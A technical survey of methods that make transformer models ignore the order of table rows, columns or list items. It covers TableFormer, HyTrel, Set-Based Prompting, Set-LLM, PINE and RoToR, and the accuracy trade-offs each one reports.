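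### Where the extra accuracy comes from

TableFormer also did better than TAPAS on tables in their original order. To find out why, Yang and colleagues added the relations to models with different position ids and measured accuracy on SQA's development questions:

| Position ids | TAPAS | With relations |
|---|---|---|
| Row, column and global | 57.6% | 62.2% |
| Column and global | 47.4% | 61.5% |
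| Global | 46.4% | 61.7% |
| Per-cell | 29.1% | 61.9% |

Adding the relations while keeping all the ids raised accuracy by 4.6 points. Replacing the ids with per-cell ids then barely changed it. The relations therefore account for the higher accuracy on the original tables, but the model becomes invariant only when the old ids are removed.

The most important relation is "same row". When Yang and colleagues merged it with "none", accuracy fell from 62.1% to 32.1%, and the share of question sequences with every answer correct fell from 38.4% to 2.8%.

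Without this relation, the model can't match songs to their lengths. "Screwed Up" has the same relation to 5:02 as to 5:00, so swapping the two lengths would give the model an equivalent input. It could still answer questions that need only one column, such as "what is the longest length?", which may be why it got about a third of the questions right.

Merging "same column" with "none" had no effect on accuracy, because two cells in the same column also share a header. When Yang and colleagues also removed the two relations between cells and their headers, accuracy fell to 54.5%. Rows have no headers in this design, so no other relation can replace "same row".

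The relations add few parameters. The base model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its 13 relations need 12 × 12 × 13 = 1,872 parameters, while dropping the row and column vectors removes about 786,000. But adding a bias for every pair of tokens made training about 20% slower, and representing each relation as a vector instead of a single number made it more than seven times slower.

The biases also have to be added after the division by √d. Adding them before it lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 60.7%. In BERT's base model √d is 8, so the division would shrink each bias to an eighth of its size.

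### Masks that block unrelated cells

A mask can also show which cells belong together by letting each cell attend only to the question and to cells in its own row and column. In the song table, 5:02 could then attend to "Screwed Up" and 5:00, but not to "Ghetto Queen". Information about "Ghetto Queen" could still reach 5:02 in two layers, through either of those two cells.

When Yang and colleagues added such a mask to TAPAS, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 45.2%. They concluded that the mask was too strict. A mask is equivalent to a bias of minus infinity for unrelated cells in every head and layer. TableFormer can learn nearly the same effect where it helps and leave other heads free to compare distant cells. A bias of −10, for example, multiplies an attention weight by about 0.00005. TableFormer's biases also start at zero, so training begins with BERT's usual attention pattern, which a mask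 would disrupt from the start.

However, masks don't always lower accuracy. On WikiSQL, Mouravieff and colleagues' version of BART with a mask and per-cell ids did better than the one with all three kinds of id and no mask. WikiSQL's questions are simple, so they may require fewer comparisons between unrelated cells.

A mask can also reduce computation, which TableFormer's biases do not. In a table with 2,659 rows and 11 columns, the average size in MMTU, each cell would attend to 2,669 cells instead of all 29,249.

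This kind of mask is compatible with invariance because a shuffle moves the mask's entries the same way it moves B's. But the masked version of TAPAS kept its row, column and global ids, so order could still affect its answers.

### Tables as hypergraphs

*HYTREL* (Chen, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) introduces an encoder, HyTrel, that represents a table as a hypergraph instead of a sequence. A hypergraph consists of nodes and groups of nodes, called hyperedges. Each cell is a node, and each row, each column and the whole table is a hyperedge, so the song table has four nodes and five hyperedges.

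A column's vector starts from its header, and the table's vector starts from its caption. Rows have no text of their own, so their vectors start from random numbers. These numbers must be the same for every row, because different numbers would act as row ids.

Each of HyTrel's 12 layers then does three things:

1. Each hyperedge collects information from its cells. The row with "Screwed Up" and 5:02 takes a weighted average over those two cells, and the Length column takes one over 5:02 and 5:00.
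2. A small network combines the result with the hyperedge's previous vector.
3. Each cell collects information from its row, its column and the table.

The weighted averages use a learned query that is the same for every set, so the order of the cells has no effect. The method also needs fewer connections than full attention. A table with ten rows and five columns has 50 cells, each belonging to three sets, which makes 150 connections. Full attention would connect 2,500 pairs of cells.

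In a test on 5,000 tables, shuffling rows and columns almost never changed HyTrel's vectors. Shuffling did change the vectors of TaBERT, an encoder that reads tables as sequences, and moving columns changed them more than moving rows.

An encoder that gave every table the same vector would also be invariant, but it would be useless. Chen, Sarkar and colleagues therefore prove that HyTrel represents two tables identically only if one is a reordering of the other. The proof assumes a one-to-one match between tables and the grids of 0s and 1s that record which cells belong to which hyperedges. This is a strong assumption, because all tables of the same size have the same memberships, whatever their cells contain. The experimental evidence is more convincing, since HyTrel scored close to 100% in the earlier test that compared reordered tables with tables whose records were false.

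HyTrel loses the order of tokens within a cell, which does matter. It starts each cell as the average of its token vectors, so "Paris to London" and "London to Paris" get the same starting vector. TableFormer's per-cell ids distinguish the two.

Building a table's structure into the model seems to reduce how much the model has to learn from data. Without pretraining, HyTrel had an F1 score of 92.7% at identifying the type of data in a column, compared with 89.0% for TaBERT. With pretraining, the scores were 93.5% and 91.4%. But HyTrel encodes only tables, so it can't answer a question without another model.

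### Encoders that restart ids or follow headers

An encoder that reads one record at a time can't be affected by row order, so only column order remains to be handled. Jung and Yoon (2026) present such an encoder, NAVI, in *Segment-driven Structural Induction and Semantic Alignment for Heterogeneous Tabular Representation*. NAVI reads a record as segments such as "Title: Screwed Up" and "Length: 5:02", and restarts the position ids in each segment. It also adds a header vector to every token in the segment, so the model can tell which tokens belong together.

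Jung and Yoon hid some of the headers and asked several encoders to predict them. On product tables, shuffling the columns barely changed NAVI's accuracy (99.95% before, 99.97% after), while BERT fell from 94.0% to 87.3% and TAPAS from 30.0% to 26.8%. Jung and Yoon attribute NAVI's stability to a training method that aligns similar columns across tables. But the restarted ids alone may explain it, since the proof for TableFormer also applies to segments that keep their ids and header vectors when they move.

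*Universal Encoders for Modular Relational Deep Learning* (2026) similarly treats a record as a set of columns, each with its name, value and summary statistics, and combines the columns into one vector. Encoders like these suit tasks about single records, but finding the longest song would require another component to compare the records.

*Permutation Invariant Strategy Using Transformer Encoders for Table Understanding* (Dash, Bagchi and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to produce invariant representations with existing text encoders, without further pretraining. Dash and colleagues tested it on labelling columns, extracting relations and linking cells to known entities.

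Other encoders reduce the effect of order without guaranteeing invariance. *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* (Tchuitcheu, Lu and Dooms, 2026) embeds each cell separately, then trains a second encoder on paths that connect cells with their row and column headers. The paper reports that this encoder's embeddings are more stable than those of language models that read the table as text.

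Their test moves every row and column out of its original place and measures how similar the cell embeddings are before and after. Because the measure, centered kernel alignment, ignores rotation and scaling, a perfect score means that the embeddings have kept their arrangement relative to one another, but the vectors themselves may still have changed. Such a change could affect a search system that compares new vectors with stored ones.

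### When a language model still reads the text

HyTrel cannot answer questions, so Li, Ye and colleagues built TAMO, which connects a similar hypergraph encoder to a language model. TAMO averages the vectors of all cells and hyperedges into one, converts it to the size of a token embedding and puts it at the start of the prompt. The language model then receives this vector, the table as text, and the question.

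Even if the encoder is invariant, the whole system isn't, because shuffling the table changes the text. The table shows how often Llama 2-7B gave the same answer to StructQA's questions before and after a shuffle:

| What the training changed in the language model | Text only | With TAMO's table vector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.1% | 43.8% |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 39.7% | 53.7% |
| All weights | 51.5% | 64.1% |

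(In the first row, the text-only version trained a few vectors added to the prompt, and TAMO trained its encoder.)

The table vector improved consistency by 12 to 14 points, but even the most consistent version changed its answer on 36% of the questions.

Removing the text would remove this source of order sensitivity, but also most of the table's content. When Li, Ye and colleagues gave the language model only the table vector, accuracy was about 7%. One averaged vector can hardly store the value of every cell. TableFormer doesn't have this problem because it keeps a separate vector for every token, although it selects cells instead of writing answers. Yang and colleagues note that TableFormer's attention biases would also work with BART, which can write text.

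Surprisingly, the version without text gave the same answer after the shuffle on only about 15% of questions. Given the same table vector and question both times, a model that always chose the most probable token would have scored 100%. Something must therefore have varied, perhaps the random sampling of answers, the wording of the questions or the table vector itself.

RoTA, Zeng and colleagues' successor to TAMO, suggests one way the table vector could vary with row order. Its preprocessing indexes each row's hyperedge by the row's position. If that index affects the row's starting vector, the encoder receives information about row order. This would help with StructQA's questions about numbered rows, but the encoder would no longer be invariant to row order.

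RoTA averages the cells, rows and columns separately and gives the language model three vectors instead of one. It reached 65.4% accuracy on StructQA, compared with 59.9% for Zeng and colleagues' reproduction of TAMO. The separation itself seems to help, since three copies of TAMO's single vector reached only 61.1%, and three averages of randomly grouped cells, rows and columns reached 58.3%.

RoTA was also somewhat more consistent than TAMO. When both rows and columns were shuffled, it gave the same answer on 55.0% of questions, compared with 50.6% for TAMO. The gain was 3.5 points when only the rows were shuffled and 5.0 points when only the columns were shuffled.

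Because Zeng and colleagues shuffled only the text, the language model received the same three vectors each time, as it would from a perfectly invariant encoder. It still changed 45% of its answers, so a better table encoder alone would not make them consistent.

### Relation biases inside a language model

The alternative is to put TableFormer's biases into the language model itself. Li, Ye and colleagues decided against this because changing the positional encoding would require extensive retraining for every new model. *DeepTable* (Yen, Lin and Tseng, 2026) avoids much of that retraining by leaving the positional encoding unchanged. It adds two learned biases to each attention head, one for tokens in the same row and one for tokens in the same column, and fine-tunes the model with TableLoRA.

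On HiTab, the biases raised Llama 3's accuracy from 58.6% to 74.0%, DeepSeek-7B's from 46.9% to 52.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 62.4% to 65.4%. The gain for Qwen is the most reliable because Yen and colleagues trained both versions themselves. For the other two models, they took the lower figures from the TableLoRA paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gains.

Letting the model learn the size of the biases was important. When the TableLoRA paper tested fixed values of 1 for tokens in the same cell and 0.5 for tokens in the same row or column, accuracy on HiTab was 40.5% to 41.0%, compared with 48.9% without the fixed values.

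*TabuLM* (Rakshitha, Yashwanth and Ntakirutimana, 2026) uses similar biases in an encoder for tables in Kinyarwanda, a language spoken in Rwanda. The biases add only 24 parameters, three for each of the model's eight attention heads.

Neither model is invariant to row and column order, because both keep row and column numbers as well as the usual position information. DeepTable's language models also have a causal mask, which no bias can override. In the song table, "Screwed Up" can't attend to 5:02 unless the columns are swapped, however large the "same row" bias is.

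## How can a pretrained language model be made to ignore the order of a set?

TableFormer's proof works because the model has no causal mask, but nearly all current language models have one. Making such a model ignore the order of a list requires changing both the position ids and the mask. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) notes that reordering a list of options changes both the tokens' positions and which other tokens each can attend to.

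Cheng and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 75 four-option questions about images, with the options in all 24 orders. Wherever an option appeared in the list, fixed ids gave it the same position ids, and a fixed mask let it attend to the same other options.

| Position ids | Mask | Same answer in all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the list | Follows the list | 49.3% |
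| Fixed | Follows the list | 20.0% |
| Follow the list | Fixed | 26.7% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 96.0% |

Either change alone made the model less consistent. This is probably because the ids and the mask no longer matched, so some tokens could attend to tokens with higher ids than their own, which never happens in ordinary use.

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) blocked attention between two responses that Llama-3-8B had to compare, but kept their position ids unchanged. On reasoning problems, the model picked the better response 66.7% of the time when that response came second and 43.7% when it came first.

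### Set-Based Prompting

McIlroy-Young and colleagues change both the ids and the mask without any training, a method they call Set-Based Prompting. Their example is "the aptly quick light reddy brown fox", where "aptly quick" and "light reddy brown" form a set of two phrases. If each word is one token, the method works like this:

| Word | Ordinary id | New id | Words it can attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
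| the | 1 | 1 | the |
| aptly | 2 | 2 | the, aptly |
| quick | 3 | 3 | the, aptly, quick |
| light | 4 | 2 | the, light |
| reddy | 5 | 3 | the, light, reddy |
| brown | 6 | 4 | the, light, reddy, brown |
| fox | 7 | 5 | all seven words |

Both phrases start at id 2, and "fox" gets the next id after the longer phrase. Words in one phrase can't attend to words in the other.

The theorem says that reordering the items of the set does not change any token's attention output. The proof has three cases:

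1. A token before the set, such as "the", can't attend to the set at all, so reordering the set can't affect it.
2. A token inside the set, such as "reddy", attends only to the text before the set and to earlier tokens in its own item. These keep their ids when the items move.
3. A token after the set, such as "fox", attends to every item. The tokens in each item keep their ids, so the same terms enter the weighted average in a different order, and the sum is the same.

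As in TableFormer's proof, the argument repeats in every layer, so the last token of the prompt gives the same prediction for every order.

The proof doesn't require blocking attention between the phrases. A mask that compared the new ids instead of places in the sequence would also be unaffected by reordering. But "aptly" would then attend to "light", which has the same id, and no two tokens in a training sequence shared an id. McIlroy-Young and colleagues block this attention to keep the input closer to the training data, although "fox" still attends to pairs of words with the same id.

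Set-Based Prompting was tested with eight models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and on MMLU, with the options in quotation marks instead of labelled with letters. For comparison, each unmodified model also answered the questions with the options in the usual order and reversed. On CommonsenseQA, for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting was between the share of questions the unmodified model got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least one. This is a lenient test, because a model can lose several points of accuracy and still be within that range.

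In a test with all 24 orders of the MMLU options, Set-Based Prompting did at least as well as a typical order with the Llama 2 models, but only about as well as the worst order with Llama 3.

The loss can be much larger. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions where one of several documents contained the answer. The unmodified model's accuracy was about 53% regardless of the number of documents. With Set-Based Prompting, accuracy fell to 42.5% for 10 documents, 26.3% for 20 and 14.1% for 30. On MMLU, Set-Based Prompting reduced accuracy from 65.5% to 31.6%.

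More documents mean more tokens with the same id, which may explain why accuracy falls as the list grows. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran a test with ten documents and found that splitting them into a few groups worked better than treating all ten as separate items. But the documents within each group were still read in order, so that order could again affect the model's output.

Set-Based Prompting takes slightly less computation than an ordinary prompt because the mask removes some pairs of tokens. It also uses fewer position ids, since a set needs only as many as its longest item. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues split a 6,018-token Wikipedia article into its sections and gave them to Llama 2 7B as a set, the model wrote a coherent summary. When given the same article as ordinary text, which was too long for it, the model produced garbled output.

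### Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer make larger changes and then fine-tune the model to use them. Their method has four steps:

1. They remove the position ids.
2. They replace the causal mask with one that lets all tokens in the prompt attend to each other. Tokens in the response still attend only to the prompt and to earlier response tokens.
3. They add new ids that restart at the same number for every item in a set.
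4. They block attention between different items in the same set.

The first two steps turn the prompt into a bag of words, and the third restores the order of words within each item. The fourth is necessary because shared ids don't show which words belong together. Suppose one prompt contains the facts "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another contains "Paris is awful" and "London is great". If both facts start at id 8, the ids are the same in the two prompts:

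| Id | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Paris, London | Paris, London |
| 9 | is, is | is, is |
| 10 | great, awful | awful, great |

If every token can attend to every other, the two prompts are the same collection of words and ids, so the model must give them the same answer. With the fourth step, "great" can attend to "Paris" but not "London" in the first prompt, and to "London" but not "Paris" in the second.

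Set-LLM's mask isolates items less than Set-Based Prompting does. Items can attend to the text after the set, and that text can attend to them, so information from one item can reach another through that text in two layers.

Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge after each step. The extra pretraining in the last two rows used about 10,000 general instructions and answers:

| Version of Gemma 2B | Average over all orders | Correct in every order |
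|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.20% | 23.72% |
| Step 1 | 35.70% | 14.76% |
| Steps 1–2 | 32.08% | 32.08% |
| Steps 1–3 | 51.28% | 51.28% |
| Steps 1–4 (Set-LLM) | 57.76% | 57.76% |
| Ordinary, extra pretraining | 56.32% | 26.88% |
| Set-LLM, extra pretraining | 65.02% | 65.02% |

Set-LLM's average accuracy was 8.7 points higher than the ordinary model's when both had the same extra pretraining, but only 2.6 points higher without it. ARC-Challenge has 1,119 training questions, which may be too few for the model to adjust fully to its new mask and ids. On the other three benchmarks, which have at least 9,000 training questions each, Set-LLM with extra pretraining led by about 2 points.

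Set-LLM also did better than voting, and it needed only one run. On ARC-Challenge, the ordinary model with extra pretraining reached 59.6% with a vote over all 24 orders. Across five base models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM was more accurate than voting in 16 of 20 comparisons.

Fine-tuning on a small set of questions could make a model worse at others. Egressy and Stühmer checked this by training on each benchmark and testing on the other three. Set-LLM did better than both the fine-tuned and the original base model in 10 of 12 cases. All four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so the tests don't measure whether the model would still write or answer questions about long documents as well as before.

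### PINE

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, needs no training but still lets the items attend to each other. Language models learn with the causal mask, so they are used to attending to tokens with lower ids than their own. PINE preserves this by treating each document as the last one whenever its tokens attend to others. For each document, it works as follows:

1. It computes attention weights without position information. The importance of document D₂ to document D₁ is the sum of the weights from D₁'s tokens to D₂'s tokens, divided by the number of tokens in D₂.
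2. It sorts the other documents by importance, with the most important one closest to D₁. If D₂ is more important to D₁ than D₃ is, the order is D₃, D₂, D₁.
3. It gives the tokens ids in this order and computes attention as usual. Within each document, the causal mask still applies.

PINE sorts the documents by the same method for each token that follows them, including each token of the answer. It repeats all of this in every layer and attention head, so a document can have many different positions during a single run.

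The importance scores depend only on the documents' contents, so the new ids, and therefore the first layer's output, don't depend on the documents' order in the prompt. The same argument then applies to every later layer.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge chooses the better of two responses. The table shows accuracy on its reasoning problems. The column of means is calculated from the two columns before it:

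| Judge | Better response first | Better response second | Mean of the two | Reported for random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

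Wang and colleagues emphasise gains of 8 to 10 points over random order. But accuracy in random order should be close to the mean of the accuracies in the two fixed orders, since the better response comes first about half the time. For four of the five judges, the reported random-order accuracy is well below that mean, and for three of them it is lower than in either fixed order. Compared with the mean, PINE gained 3.6 to 6.5 points for three judges and less than 1 point for the other two.

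On questions with retrieved documents, PINE made accuracy independent of where the answer was, but didn't clearly improve average accuracy. With PINE, Llama-3-70B's average was 1.2 points higher than the unmodified model's with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20. Most of PINE's advantage over methods that isolate documents came from letting the documents attend to each other. Sorting them by importance added only 0.3 points with 10 documents and 1.5 with 20, but the proof of order invariance requires it.

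PINE took about twice as long as the unmodified model when comparing two responses and about eight times as long with 20 documents. Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code, so an optimised version could be faster.

### One order for every layer

Yoon and colleagues' RoToR simplifies PINE by sorting the items only once, for example alphabetically. RoToR then rotates this order so that each item comes last when it attends to the others. If the sorted order is A, B, C, D, the order is C, D, A, B for item B and D, A, B, C for item C. For the text after the set, the order is always A, B, C, D.

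This avoids PINE's repeated sorting, and an item's neighbours stay nearly the same throughout the model. With 30 documents, RoToR took 43% less time than PINE. It was also more accurate on document questions, as these averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show:

| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 52.6% | 52.7% | 52.8% | 65.5% |
| PINE | 58.8% | 55.7% | 54.3% | 63.6% |
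| RoToR | 61.5% | 60.0% | 59.2% | 62.8% |

The results were less favourable for other models. Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy with 20 documents was 72.5% when the answer came first and 58.2% when it came last. With RoToR, accuracy was about 63% in both cases, an improvement only when the answer came last.

RoToR removes the effect of the input order, but the model can still favour some places in the sorted order, so a document's spelling can affect how well the model uses it when the sorting is alphabetical. With 30 documents, Llama's accuracy was 59.2% with alphabetical sorting, 57.8% with reverse alphabetical, and 60.8% when another model sorted the documents by relevance to the question.

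PINE and RoToR both lowered accuracy on MMLU, possibly because options like "none of the above" depend on order. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran the original model and RoToR on each question and used the more confident answer, after adding 0.2 to the original model's confidence. This recovered the lost accuracy, raising the average to 65.7%. But the standard deviation across orders was 0.9 points, compared with 1.0 for the original model alone, so almost all of the gain in consistency was lost.

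### Do the items need to attend to each other?

For some tasks, isolating the items works well. Khan and Logesh (2026), in *Maya a1*, studied the decision model Laya, which scores all the options in one run. It has no causal mask, but in its standard layout each option has different position ids. They fine-tuned it on the same 2,818 examples in three ways and tested it on 951 questions:

| Version of Laya | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
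|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned without shuffling | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled options | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned with shared ids and isolated options | 0.5% | 86.0% |

Changing the structure nearly eliminated flips with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with another language model, which wrote and labelled the questions. Laya's options can still influence each other, because two further layers compare their vectors after the main encoder has processed them separately. These layers have no position information, so they don't reintroduce order information.

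*Prism-1* (2026) goes further and makes each option's score independent of its rivals as well as its position.

Other tasks need more interaction between the items in a set. Cheng and colleagues treated an image and a question about it as a set of two items and tested models on A-OKVQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Before any further training, blocking attention between the image and the question lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average accuracy from 79.3% to 56.5%. Letting them attend to each other in both directions raised it to 79.9%. InternVL3.5-4B fell from 77.4% to 53.9% with attention blocked and recovered to 71.8% with two-way attention. LLaVA fell from 53.8% to 38.8% with attention blocked, and scored only 35.5% with two-way attention.

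Items can attend to each other without causing the confusion between "great" and "awful". In Cheng and colleagues' version, a word can attend to every word in the other items but not to later words in its own. "Paris" therefore can't attend to "great" in "Paris is great", but it can if "great" is in the item about London, and this difference indicates which words belong together.

### Rounding can break an exact guarantee

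The proofs for these methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round as they add. Most language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum rounds back down, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Reordering a list can change the order of such sums in every layer, and the small differences can accumulate.

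Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on the same 75 questions. These are the shares of questions that got the same answer in all 24 orders:

| Arithmetic | Unmodified LLaVA | Shared ids and isolated options |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 49.3% | 93.3% |
| 32-bit | 48.0% | 100% |
| 16-bit, with attention sums in a fixed order | 46.7% | 100% |

More precise arithmetic did not make the unmodified model more consistent, so rounding was not the cause. With the new structure, 32-bit arithmetic made all the answers agree but left tiny differences in the probabilities. To remove these, the software sorted the options by content before each attention step, which fixed the order of the sums, and restored the original order afterwards.

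Egressy and Stühmer trained Set-LLM in 16-bit arithmetic but tested it in 32-bit, and found no inconsistencies. The greater precision makes each run slower.

However, reordering the input can still flip some predictions in 32-bit arithmetic. Biloš and colleagues tested the tabular foundation model Mitra, which is invariant to row and column order by design, on 48 datasets, reordering each 20 times. The probabilities changed by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, and at least 99.5% of predictions stayed the same. The largest change in a dataset was typically 1 to 3 percentage points, enough to flip a close decision.

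Another problem with PINE is that its importance scores fall in such a narrow range that rounding in 16-bit arithmetic makes many of them equal. With 30 documents, Yoon and colleagues found only 17.3 distinct scores on average. If the software breaks ties by the original order, that order can affect the answer. Alphabetical sorting avoids this because only identical items can tie, and swapping identical items changes nothing. Even so, RoToR's accuracy for Llama with 20 documents ranged from 59.6% to 61.4% depending on where the answer was. Rounding elsewhere in the model may explain this variation.

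### Comparing the methods

| Method | Guarantee in exact arithmetic | Training | Attention between items | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-Based Prompting | Yes | None | No | Slightly less computation than an ordinary prompt |
| Set-LLM | Yes | Fine-tuning, ideally with extra pretraining | Only through text outside the set | About the same as the base model at equal precision |
| PINE | Yes, if no importance scores tie | None | Yes | About 2 times as long with 2 responses and 8 times with 20 documents |
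| RoToR | Yes | None | Yes | 10% less than PINE with 4 options and 43% less with 30 documents |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Distillation on about 1,600 questions | Optional | One run |

Set-LLM has the strongest results for a short list of options, provided that the model can be fine-tuned. When the list of documents is long and training isn't possible, RoToR looks better than PINE, although the evidence comes from fairly small models. All of these methods require access to the model's internal calculations, so a user who can only send text to a commercial model can't apply them.

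The training method also matters. Cheng and colleagues compared distillation, which trained only small added matrices, with fine-tuning the whole language model on the correct answers. Both used the same questions and the same new structure. Distillation gave higher average accuracy for all three models, by 1.9 to 3.6 points.

### From a list to a table

The simplest way to apply these methods to a table is to treat each row as an item and repeat the column names in it, as in "Title: Screwed Up, Length: 5:02". The answer then doesn't depend on row order, but it can still depend on column order, which usually matters more.

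Treating each cell as a separate item would also remove the effect of column order, but the model could no longer match each length to its song. TableFormer had the same kind of problem without its "same row" relation.

A table therefore needs a mask that encodes which cells belong together. Each cell could start from the same position id and attend to the cells in its own row and column, including the header, whether they come before or after it. The question would follow the table and attend to all of it. If rows or columns were reordered, the mask's entries would move with the cells, so TableFormer's proof would apply. Mouravieff and colleagues used a similar mask and per-cell ids in BART, whose encoder has no causal mask.

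A decoder-only model would probably need fine-tuning to use such a mask, because its cells would attend to later cells and many tokens would share an id. McIlroy-Young and colleagues expect their method could handle sets inside sets, but they expect attention in loops would require training. Two cells that attend to each other form such a loop.

Training a model without the causal mask may not be enough to make it ignore order. *From Table to Cell* (2026) measured how well models' attention picked out the relevant cells of a table under five row orders. The results for DiffuLLaMA, a version of Llama further trained to attend in both directions, were no more stable across those orders than the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has a causal mask.

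Two-dimensional ids don't make a model ignore order either. Wen and colleagues' 2D-RoPE uses half of each query and key to encode the distance between rows and the other half to encode the distance between columns. A row distance of zero shows that two cells share a row, which is useful whatever order the rows are in. But the distance between two different rows changes when one of them moves. An invariant version would have to record only whether two cells share a row.

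No one appears to have built a decoder-only language model that is exactly invariant to the order of both a table's rows and its columns. Yoon and colleagues mention tables as a use for RoToR, but they tested it only on lists, and it handles only a single set with ordinary text before and after it. Mitra is invariant to both orders, but it predicts labels and does not generate text.

Sorting the table before the model reads it would achieve the same consistency without changing the model. Software could put the columns in alphabetical order by header, then sort the rows by their contents. If no two headers were the same, every ordering of a table's rows and columns would produce the same text. For the two songs, the columns would be Length and Title, and "Ghetto Queen" would come first because its length, 5:00, sorts first.

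The sorting has to happen outside the model. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer with only attention layers can't learn to put a shuffled sequence back in a standard order, even when the input describes how it was shuffled. The causal mask stops information from moving from later tokens to earlier ones.

Alphabetical order makes the layout consistent, but it is still arbitrary, so the model might do no better than on a randomly shuffled table. Adding or renaming a column could also move the others and change the model's answer to a question that has nothing to do with that column.

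## What can a model no longer do once order is removed?

TableFormer can't answer a question about the order of a table's rows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and found four such questions in SQA. Three ask which entry is at the top, and the fourth asks which one is listed first. TableFormer receives the same information whichever row is at the top, so it can get these questions right only by luck.

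*The Power of Order* found that such questions are also rare in other benchmarks, at most 3.0%. But it searched for words such as "first" and "last", so it could have missed questions like "who came right after Spain?" or "how many games did they win in a row?"

### Tables whose rows are in order for a reason

These figures are for Wikipedia tables and financial reports and the questions people wrote about them, so they may be far too low for other uses. Suppose a bank account starts the day with 100 pounds, and a ledger lists that day's three entries without times: −80, +50 and −60. The balance goes from 100 to 20, 70 and then 10. If the last two entries are swapped, it goes to 20, −40 and then 10. An order-blind model can still work out the final balance, but not whether the account was ever overdrawn.

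Rankings and time series have the same problem if they lack a column for place or time. Hourly temperature readings of 3, 4, 6 and 9 degrees show that the temperature is rising, but without their order a model can compute only statistics such as the average and the range. It couldn't forecast the next reading with any confidence.

Filtering is necessary in a shuffle test, but it also favors invariant models in comparisons with others, because it removes exactly the questions on which they should do worse. Such a comparison therefore measures the benefits of invariance but not its main drawback. To measure that drawback, a developer has to test the removed questions separately, with the tables in their original order.

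The simplest remedy is to write the order into the table as a value. If each ledger entry is numbered from 1 to 3, the numbers move with their rows, so shuffling the rows doesn't destroy the sequence. This would suit TableFormer, since its rank vectors already encode how the numbers in a column compare. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest adding row and column order back for questions that depend on it.

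But numbering the rows of every table would undo the benefit of removing order. In a list of customers, the numbers would again let a model learn that answers tend to be in late rows. Someone has to decide which tables need row numbers, and add them before any software re-sorts the rows.

### When position is a column's only name

Removing column order can cause a different problem for models that don't use column headers. In the song table, the headers "Title" and "Length" show what each column contains, wherever it is, but the tabular foundation models TabPFNv2, TabICL and Mitra use only the values. If two columns contain similar values, these models may be able to tell them apart only by position.

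Suppose a table has three columns of 0s and 1s, and the label to predict is simply the value in the first column. All eight possible rows are equally common. If a model treats each row as an unordered bag of values, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) are the same bag, although their labels are 1 and 0. The model can use only the number of 1s:

| Number of 1s | Rows | Labels | Best prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
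| 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |

Biloš and colleagues prove that the best possible accuracy is 6 out of 8, or 75%. More training data can't raise this limit, because the model has already lost the information it needs. With 11 columns, the same calculation gives a limit of about 62%. If the label were instead the most common value in the row, the model could get every row right from the number of 1s alone.

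Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *TabICL*, call this problem representation collapse. Their example is a dataset called balance-scale, which describes a scale with a weight on each side. Its four columns give the left weight, the left distance from the centre, the right weight and the right distance, each from 1 to 5. The side with the larger product of weight and distance goes down. The values 1, 2, 2 and 4 can produce all three outcomes:

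| Left weight | Left distance | Right weight | Right distance | Products | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 and 2 | Left side goes down |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 and 4 | Balance |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 and 8 | Right side goes down |

The dataset contains all 625 combinations of values, so all four columns have the same distribution. A model that treats each row as a bag can get at most 323 rows right, or 51.7%. This limit comes from grouping the rows by their values, as in the three-column example. Always choosing the same side gets 46.1%.

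However, a model can be invariant to column order without treating each row as a bag of values. Reordering a table's columns moves the values in the same way in every row, which preserves the table's meaning. A model that treats rows as bags also ignores reordering the values in one row alone, which can turn a left-heavy scale into a right-heavy one. The model needs to ignore the first kind of change but stay sensitive to the second.

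### How three models tell columns apart

TabICL processes a table in three stages. The first handles each column separately and turns every cell into a vector. For a cell with value c, this is

e = w ⊙ c + b

where ⊙ multiplies each entry of w by c. The vectors w and b depend on the cell's value and on the other values in its column. Qu and colleagues found that columns with similarly shaped distributions get similar representations, which in effect identify the columns. But if two columns have the same distribution, the same value gets the same vector in both.

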